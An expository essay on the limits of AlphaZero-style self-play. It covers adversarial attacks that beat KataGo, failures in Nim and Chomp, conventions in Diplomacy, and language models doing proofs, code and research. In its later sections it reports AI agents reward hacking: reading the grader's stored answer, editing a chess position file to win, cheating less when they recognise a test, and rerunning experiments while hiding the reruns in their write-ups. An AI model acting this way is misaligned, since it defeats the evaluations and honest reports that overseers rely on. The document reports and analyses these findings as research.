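Go is a better test than robots or self-driving cars of whether AlphaZero's two advantages are enough, because it has both an exact win condition and an exact simulator, while robots and cars lack the simulator. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, also has the deep network, search and computing power that early chess programs lacked. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. By 2022 its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, and it was far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Researchers then trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time, even though they lose to amateurs.

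### Training an opponent against KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) calls these programs adversaries. An adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights, so the researchers first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

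The adversaries practised with the same kind of simulator and win condition as KataGo. The main difference was the opponent. Any weakness they found was therefore one that practice under these conditions could reveal, even though KataGo's self-play had missed it.

The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left a few stones inside the area KataGo controlled elsewhere. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones, so KataGo got no points for that area and lost.

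Under human scoring, the stray stones would probably have counted as dead, and KataGo would have won. But Wang and colleagues had set KataGo to play by a version of Tromp-Taylor that was at least as common in its training as any other rule set, and had turned off the optional features that make it pass when human players would. They therefore reject the explanation that KataGo was simply playing by human rules. KataGo failed at the objective it had trained on. But if its designers mainly wanted it to win games as people score them, that objective was slightly inexact, and the adversary exploited the difference.

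Wang and colleagues easily removed this weakness by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the corrected version, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo loses so many stones that it also loses the game under human scoring. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture.

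With 4,096 visits (passes through the search tree) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. In July 2026, by contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in ordinary play with a two-stone advantage. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin was not confident he could do so consistently. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI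 in two-stone handicap Go match* values the two stones at about 18 points.

The attack that beat KataGo can also beat other superhuman programs. Without any training against them, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have since used the attack to beat both.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave a likely explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post *Beyond the Board*. Rings of this kind are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn about them, and what it learns from other fights doesn't carry over well enough. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's training games have started from positions with such rings, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning.

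Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries. For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each new attack. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which Wu had suggested might be causing the weakness, with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

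| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
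| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* on the website of FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study. All the defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, yet the last adversary won 42% of games with about a quarter as much training computation. To a person, the new attacks look like small variations on the old one. Wu pointed out that rings can differ in size, in the space inside them and in many other ways, and that each adversary settles on the first weakness it finds.

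Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could capture one back, but the superko rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, blocks the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though more search made it less effective. Wu found that changing the superko rule did not affect the network's predictions for these positions. KataGo's training had included games with superko rules, but these rules affect the result so rarely that the network had apparently not learned when they matter.

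*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 of the original adversary's games. But these were recorded games, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that resisting a known attack is much easier than resisting a new one.

Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. If neither copy of a program can exploit a ring, training does little to discourage either from making one. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, although this may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter and found that they generally made programs harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every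 one of them in more than half its games.

### Nim and Chomp: checking against perfect play

Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so researchers find KataGo's mistakes only when something exploits them. In simpler games such as Nim, they can check every move. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To choose a move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

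Suppose the heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. In binary these are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The columns contain one, two, two and five ones, so the first player can win. Removing the whole heap of 9 leaves zero, two, two and four ones, all of them even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program from this starting position and from similar ones with six and seven heaps. They then tested whether its value network could tell winning positions from losing ones:

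| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy network was also barely better than random at picking the winning move. The game is tiny compared with Go, and a program that stored the correct value of each position could play it perfectly. The network did poorly because neural networks struggle to learn parity, or whether a number is odd or even. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins only when the number of heaps is odd. Someone who can see all but one of the places where a heap might be therefore cannot tell who is winning, whereas seeing most of a Go or chess board usually gives a good idea.

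Zhou and Riis used a small network and at most 100 search passes per move, so a larger program might handle seven heaps. But they expect the same problem to return with more heaps, and adjusting the training settings did little to help.

A Go program can be a champion, which wins from the usual starting position, without being an expert, which finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can win by steering games towards positions it knows. KataGo is close to being a champion against ordinary opponents, but adversarial programs beat it by steering games towards positions it doesn't know.

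*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports a similar test on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. In sample games on square boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins, the program found the best move whenever it could win. On a 10 by 11 board, it chose a winning move only 47% of the time when one existed, and its opening move was wrong in all 60 test games. In Connect Four, it matched perfect play on 79% of moves.

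Self-play falls short partly because an exact win condition scores whole games rather than individual positions. If a player in a losing position wins because the opponent makes a mistake, training labels that position as a win. In the Connect Four test games, players went on to win from 14% of losing positions. Stronger play should reduce these errors, but until play improves, the program has to learn from the wrong labels.

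Kong and colleagues then added training on the best moves calculated by a perfect solver. The program played all 60 games on the 10 by 11 Chomp board without a mistake, and its accuracy in Connect Four rose to 85%. The solver used only the rules, so the simulator and win condition already contained the information the program needed, but self-play had failed to extract it. Even the improved Chomp program found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves, so it was still closer to a champion than an expert.

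### Why self-play can work without knowing the opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the first player's average score when the players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, for any finite game of this kind,

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The left side is the best score that the first player can guarantee against any opponent, and the right side is the lowest score that the second player can hold the first to. Policies that achieve this score form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If the game favours neither side, a player with an equilibrium policy will not lose on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time.

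This explains how AlphaZero could train without playing Stockfish. If self-play finds an equilibrium policy, that policy is safe against opponents the program has never played. But simple self-play doesn't always find one. A program that learns only to beat its latest version could cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. *GARIP* (2026) suggests that this depends on the game. It compared simple self-play with a method that uses a running average as a reference during training. The averaging helped in games where simple self-play cycled, but in one board game simple self-play produced the stronger player.

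Some forms of self-play are certain to reach an equilibrium, but the proofs assume that the program keeps returning to every position and stores a separate value for each. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so KataGo must use a network to generalise from the few it encounters. The cyclic attack therefore doesn't contradict the proofs. With an exact simulator, unlimited practice could in principle remove the weakness, but no computer could play enough games.

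### Diplomacy: good play depends on the other players

In Diplomacy, unlimited practice may not be enough. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit often needs another's support to advance, and players can support one another's units. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't send messages, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

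If the game ends in a draw, player $i$, with $C_i$ supply centres, scores

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. A program can calculate these scores exactly and work out the result of any set of orders, so Diplomacy has both of AlphaZero's advantages.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained by self-play without any human data. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions on a turn, so DORA's network proposes a small set for each player. The program then estimates an equilibrium among these actions, looking one turn ahead, and tests variations on them to find better ones. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria.

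Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA on the seven-player game. One program based on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, and one copy of DORA underperformed against six programs based on human games. Both kinds of program did well among players like themselves, which suggests that the game has several equilibria and that DORA had learned one that people don't use.

Driving is a simpler example. If everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, and vice versa. A program that practised only with copies of itself could learn either convention. More practice would improve its driving, but the program would not learn from it which side people use in France.

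The scores in Diplomacy always add up to one, so the seven-player game is also zero-sum. But two players can both gain while a third loses, which makes cooperation valuable. An equilibrium policy is guaranteed to be safe only when there are two sides. With seven players, a policy from one equilibrium can do badly when the other players follow a different equilibrium.

### What later programs learned from people

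Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, addressed this with a program called Diplodocus. Starting self-play from a network that imitates people had helped earlier, but the program then drifted away from human conventions. Diplodocus therefore keeps a model of human play throughout training. Its planning algorithm gives each player $i$ the objective

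$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\parallel\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score given the other players' policies, $\pi_{-i}$. The policy $\tau_i$ imitates human games, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's policy departs from $\tau_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for departing. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B's expected score is higher by 0.1. The best policy chooses B about 23% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and about 94% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.02.

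Diplodocus models the other players with a range of values of $\lambda$ and uses a low value for itself. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from the others and searches for a strong response, instead of simply copying what a person would do.

Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played in a 200-game tournament. Each game had six people and one program, and all players were anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Diplodocus played under the same rules and scoring as DORA, but it also used information about how people play.

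Meta's Cicero, announced a month later, played the full game, in which players negotiate by private message before they move. It learned from both the moves and the messages in human games, because nothing in self-play alone would have led it to use English. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### The structure of the game as a third cause

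Diplomacy has an exact simulator in the same sense that chess does, because its rules can be simulated exactly. One could object that if the task is to play with people, an exact simulator would have to reproduce the people too, but AlphaZero's simulator didn't reproduce its opponents and AlphaZero still beat them. A program can play chess well without knowing how its opponent will play, but it often needs that knowledge to play Diplomacy well.

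The structure of the game is therefore a third cause of AlphaZero's success, alongside the objective and the simulator. Chess, shogi and Go have two players with opposed interests, so a network that plays well against a copy of itself usually plays well against anyone. In these games, a network can also generalise from the positions it has practised to most of those it will meet, which it cannot do in Nim. The cyclic attack shows that this generalisation is incomplete even in Go.

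The number of players matters less than whether they need to cooperate. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, although the two-player guarantee does not apply there. Poker players have little to gain by helping one another, so a program has few conventions to learn. A program that drives or works among people has many more to learn, and it can learn them only from people.

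## Language models on proofs, code and research experiments

Diplodocus and Cicero had to learn from human games before they could play well with people. Language models depend much more heavily on human data. A company first trains a model to predict an enormous amount of human text, then trains it on tasks by reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning begins, the model can already attempt proofs, programs and experiments, and AlphaZero's two advantages apply to these in different degrees. In formal proof, a program can check each attempt exactly, and another attempt takes little compute. Attempts at writing code also take little compute, but the tests that score them miss some mistakes. In machine-learning research, the measure of success is often clear, but a single experiment can occupy expensive chips for hours or days.

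### AlphaProof's practice with a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics using Lean. Board positions are replaced by lists of statements still to prove, and moves by tactics, such as the command that starts a proof by induction. A network suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains, a tree search explores the promising ones, and Lean computes what is left to prove after each. Lean also rejects invalid tactics and detects when a proof is finished, so it does everything for AlphaProof that the rules of chess did for AlphaZero.

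In the scoring that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe, every tactic costs one point, which favours short proofs. A tactic often splits a statement into several parts, all of which need proofs. The value of a position $s$ then depends on the part $s_i$ with the longest proof:

$$V(s) = -1 + \min_i V(s_i)$$

If one part needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the value before the split is $-1+\min(-3,-5)=-6$. Taking the minimum focuses on the hardest part, where the attempt is most likely to fail.

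AlphaZero always started from the same position and played an opponent of its own strength, whereas AlphaProof has no opponent and starts from a new position with every theorem. People had written far too few theorems in Lean for AlphaProof to practise on, so DeepMind adapted its Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the model turned about 1 million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into 80 million Lean statements.

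AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement, and when it succeeds, training makes the network more likely to choose the tactics that worked. Many of the translations were probably wrong, since the translator succeeded on its first attempt 60% of the time, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the AlphaProof paper. But a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement, so proving or disproving it is good practice even though it differs from the original problem.

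AlphaProof also trains while attempting a very hard problem. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases, and practises only on those and the original. This takes a lot of computation, but practising on the other 80 million problems may be of limited use if the hard problem is very unlike them.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, DeepMind's geometry program, solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced a combined score at silver-medal level. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had a total of nine hours. Later systems have done better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition,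 a very hard contest for North American undergraduates.

A theorem prover also has an easier task than a Go program in one respect. KataGo has to play well in every position an opponent can bring about, and one blind spot can lose the game. A prover can fail a thousand times before it finds a valid proof, because Lean rejects the failed attempts. Gaps in what the network has learned therefore slow the search or leave a theorem unproved, but they don't lead anyone to accept a false proof.

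### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, which may differ from what a mathematician meant. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so its library defines $2-3$ as 0. The familiar identity $a-b+b=a$ is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, because $2-3+3$ equals 3. Errors can also make a statement too easy to prove. If a translator accidentally includes two conditions that contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

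Such errors have affected real research. In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in an online collection of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. The proof was valid, but the collection's version of the problem lacked a condition that appears in one of Erdős's papers, which made the problem much easier. People had to notice the omission because the proof checker had no information about what Erdős intended.

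At the 2024 olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result did not depend on AlphaProof's translator. Checking a translation is usually far less work than checking a proof, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof many pages. But the objective in formal proof is only as exact as the translation. Chess needs no such translation, because there is no earlier, informal notion of checkmate that the code could get wrong.

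### OpenAI's manuscripts with and without checkable proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three over a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

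That leaves about 400 manuscripts without such code. They show that a model can write research mathematics in ordinary prose without a proof checker confirming each result. In July 2025, a version of Gemini had already reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad with proofs written in English within the contestants' time limit. Models therefore do not need a formal verifier when writing proofs, though it is less clear whether they needed one in training. A model might learn careful reasoning from problems with checkable answers and then apply it to proofs that no program has checked.

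The verifier is more clearly useful for deciding which results to believe. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, so its successes had to be separated from a much larger number of failures. Lean does this in seconds or minutes. Without it, mathematicians or another language model must do the checking, and the language model can make mistakes of its own. If a specialist needed two days for each of the 400 manuscripts, checking them all would take more than three working years. Lean also catches sign errors, which a tired reader can miss. Human judgement was also the slow step in BASALT, no matter how fast the programs could play.

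### Code that passes its tests

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right ones. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting function and tests it on three lists. A function that stores the three sorted lists and returns them would pass, and so would one that sorts properly but takes an hour on a long list. Passing tests is also weak evidence that other programmers can read and maintain the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

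This gap can come from clumsy code alone, but training on tests also rewards anything else that makes them pass, including cheating. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks, compared with 0.7% in a broader set of software tasks. One task was to make a program faster. The grading code had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3 found that answer in memory and returned it. METR thought the rate might be higher in the research tasks because the whole scoring function was visible to o3 there. If so, the rate of cheating depends partly on how much information the model has about the difference between the proxy and the goal.

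Cheating became a larger obstacle to measurement in 2026. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. As Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

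| Treatment of attempts in which Sol cheated | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The model, the tasks and the computers were the same in every row; only the scoring differed, and it changed the result more than twentyfold. This suggests that results can depend heavily on the objective even when practice is plentiful.

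Cheating rates have since fallen in some tests, perhaps partly because models recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran several Anthropic models through tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. When peralice added a line to one task's prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate on that task fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The results took only a couple of days to collect, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

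### Winning at chess by changing the board

Better tests would reduce these problems, but a study of chess suggests that even an exact win condition can be open to cheating. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them a command line on the computer that ran the game. Some models found that they were unlikely to win by ordinary play, so they edited the file that stored the position to give themselves a winning one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, sometimes did this without any hint. Older models did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not succeed.

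The rules of chess and the definition of a win were the same as AlphaZero's, but the available actions were different. AlphaZero could only choose among legal moves, so it could earn +1 only by winning a game of chess. A model with a command line can also change the program that keeps the score. An objective is therefore exact only for a particular set of actions, and AlphaZero's simulator helped to keep its objective exact by allowing only legal moves.

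This protection is harder to keep for a model that is supposed to be useful. A coding agent has to edit files and run programs to do its job. Its designers can prevent it from tampering with the tests by hiding them or putting them on a separate computer, but the agent can still write code that passes the tests and fails in use.

### Self-play with a code executor

Computers can also check questions about code that have exact answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions to train a language model by a kind of self-play. The model first acts as proposer, inventing a short Python program and an input. A code executor, an ordinary program for running Python, computes the output and rejects programs that crash or give different results when run again. The model then acts as solver. It predicts the output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a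 program that fits several examples, and the executor checks its answer.

The solver's objective is simply to be right. The proposer earns more for questions that the solver finds hard, but nothing for impossible ones. If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

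The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a question that the solver answers correctly in two attempts out of eight, and no reward for one that the solver always gets right. As the solver improves, the reward for old questions falls to zero, so the proposer has to find harder ones. Pollack and Blair's backgammon players benefited in much the same way from facing an opponent of their own strength.

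Zhao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. After this training, its average score rose by about 5 percentage points on coding tests and 15 on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. It matched or beat similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. So a model can produce its own practice problems when a code executor can check them. But predicting what a short program prints is only a proxy for the reasoning that people want from a model, and the proposer's reward does not depend on whether its questions matter to anyone.

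### Experiments that take days

A machine-learning researcher usually has a clear number to improve, such as a model's score on a benchmark after training, but getting that number may require a whole training run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), and asked for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

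Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong earlier method. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably read about SDPO in training also failed to match the paper, so having the right idea was evidently not enough. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly.

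Both agents also exploited the chance differences in score between runs of the same method. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical runs and reported the best. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless.

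Averaging reduces this error slowly, because the average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. AlphaZero's results were also noisy, since the weaker player sometimes wins, but it played enough games to average out most of the noise. If one of Epoch's training runs took 50 GPU-hours, the whole budget would cover 60 runs. When each run takes this much compute, a clear objective can become less exact, because the agent and its judges see only a noisy estimate of it. Pollack and Blair had the same problem when lucky challengers displaced better champions, even though they could play more games.

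Agents do much better on research problems with quick experiments. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and a computer can measure its speed and check its output almost at once. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, an AI method that wrote a kernel for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, in January 2026. The kernel was more than 15% better than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task called the result "legit" and thought its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. The comparison with Epoch's test is rough, since a new training method probably demands more originality than a faster kernel. Still, both tasks had a clear number to improve, but the agents succeeded on the one where each attempt took little time.

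Research tasks without a numerical score cause other difficulties. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, which means they misunderstood the objective. The agents also managed their resources badly and failed to back out of dead ends, which matters most when each attempt is expensive. The task had neither of AlphaZero's advantages, so we can't tell from it which absence did more damage.

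### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

In practice, people at AI companies supply much of the judgement that these agents lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. How easily people can check the results is only one of many things that affect a task's difficulty. The last of these rates is the lowest, even though it is fairly easy to test whether such code is fast and gives the right output.

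METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers the whole company and draws on access to internal data and staff from August to October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

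Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. This finding is compatible with Epoch's, because an agent that can't invent a training method may still write the code for a human's idea in an afternoon, letting researchers learn more from the same computing budget. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of computing for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this, so expensive experiments seem to slow AI research but not prevent it.

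The result is limited to well-specified tasks. METR's main measure combined benchmark scores, and METR warned, according to Infobae, that it covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Reinforcement learning should also work best on those tasks, so the measure may not reflect slower progress on other tasks. Outsiders can't examine this closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

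### The head start from human text

Ramez Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, expects narrow superintelligence wherever machines can generate unlimited training data and check it almost perfectly, entirely in software. Proofs, kernels and parts of coding fit that description well. But people have written a great deal about mathematics and programming, and every system described above was trained on that writing before practising.

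That start matters more in mathematics than in chess. Two players who move at random will still finish a game, and one of them will sometimes win, so AlphaZero had results to learn from at the outset. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics in a row, with 100 to choose from at each step. A prover choosing at random would find that proof once in $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, attempts, which would take about 3 million years at a million attempts a second. If learning from human proofs raises the chance of choosing the right tactic to 30% at each step, about one attempt in 170,000 will succeed, and reinforcement learning can begin. AlphaProof's network was trained on mathematical text, code and human-written Lean proofs before it began reinforcement learning.

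Absolute Zero is named for its lack of human training problems, but it started from a Qwen model trained on trillions of words. Zhao and colleagues found that self-play helped larger starting models more. With the same code executor and rewards, average scores rose by 5.7 percentage points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

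In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen mathematics model by reinforcement learning, rewarding its answers either for being correct or at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something the model had already learned, possibly including the test problems themselves. Correct rewards added less than 8 points to that gain. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, which suggests that the value of a verifier depends heavily on what the model has already learned from human text.

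## Thought experiments in which only one condition holds

Language models start with so much human writing that their results can't isolate the effect of either of AlphaZero's advantages. A thought experiment can keep one advantage perfect and remove the other completely.

### Go on physical boards

Suppose nobody could simulate Go on a computer. A program chooses the moves, a person places the stones on a wooden board, and a referee who never makes mistakes scores the finished game. The objective is still exact, but a practice game takes as long as a real one.

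Silver and colleagues list 21 million training games for AlphaZero in Go, 24 million in shogi and 44 million in chess. Played day and night on one physical board, at an hour each, the Go games would take about 2,400 years, the shogi games 2,700 and the chess games 5,000. In WGBH's *Computer Learns To Play Go At Superhuman Levels Without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver says that AlphaGo Zero quickly learned Go knowledge that people had accumulated over thousands of years. At the same pace on one board, its 4.9 million games would have taken about 560 years.

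Scoring would be a small part of the delay. If the referee needed a minute per game, AlphaZero's 21 million Go games would take 40 years to score, a sixtieth of the time needed to play them. Using 10,000 boards at once would cut the playing time to about three months. But if each board needed one person at $10 an hour, the labour would cost $210 million, compared with the few thousand dollars of computing that Eric Jang needed to rebuild AlphaGo.

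These figures cover only the practice games. If a game lasted 200 moves and someone took one second to set up the position for each of AlphaZero's 800 search passes per move, the searches would add more than 100,000 years. A program with a learned model like MuZero's would avoid this, because it would search inside the model and use the board only for the games. If EfficientZero's 500-fold reduction in the play needed to match DQN in Atari carried over to Go, training on one board would take about five years.

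A perfect judge could therefore be enough for a program that learned a lot from each game, but not for AlphaZero. But the set-up is artificial, because anyone who knows Go can write its rules as a program. Nobody can write down all the rules that govern screwing on a bottle cap, so a robot's designers can't avoid the delay that way.

### A button that scores any task

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a way to score almost anything. Programmers connect an AI's reward to a button on a wall. The AI sees a person press it a few times and comes to want more presses, much as an animal given an addictive drug comes to want more. The person can then offer a press for a working app or a better solar cell. Nobody has to define success in code, and the person can wait to press the button until they are sure they won't regret it.

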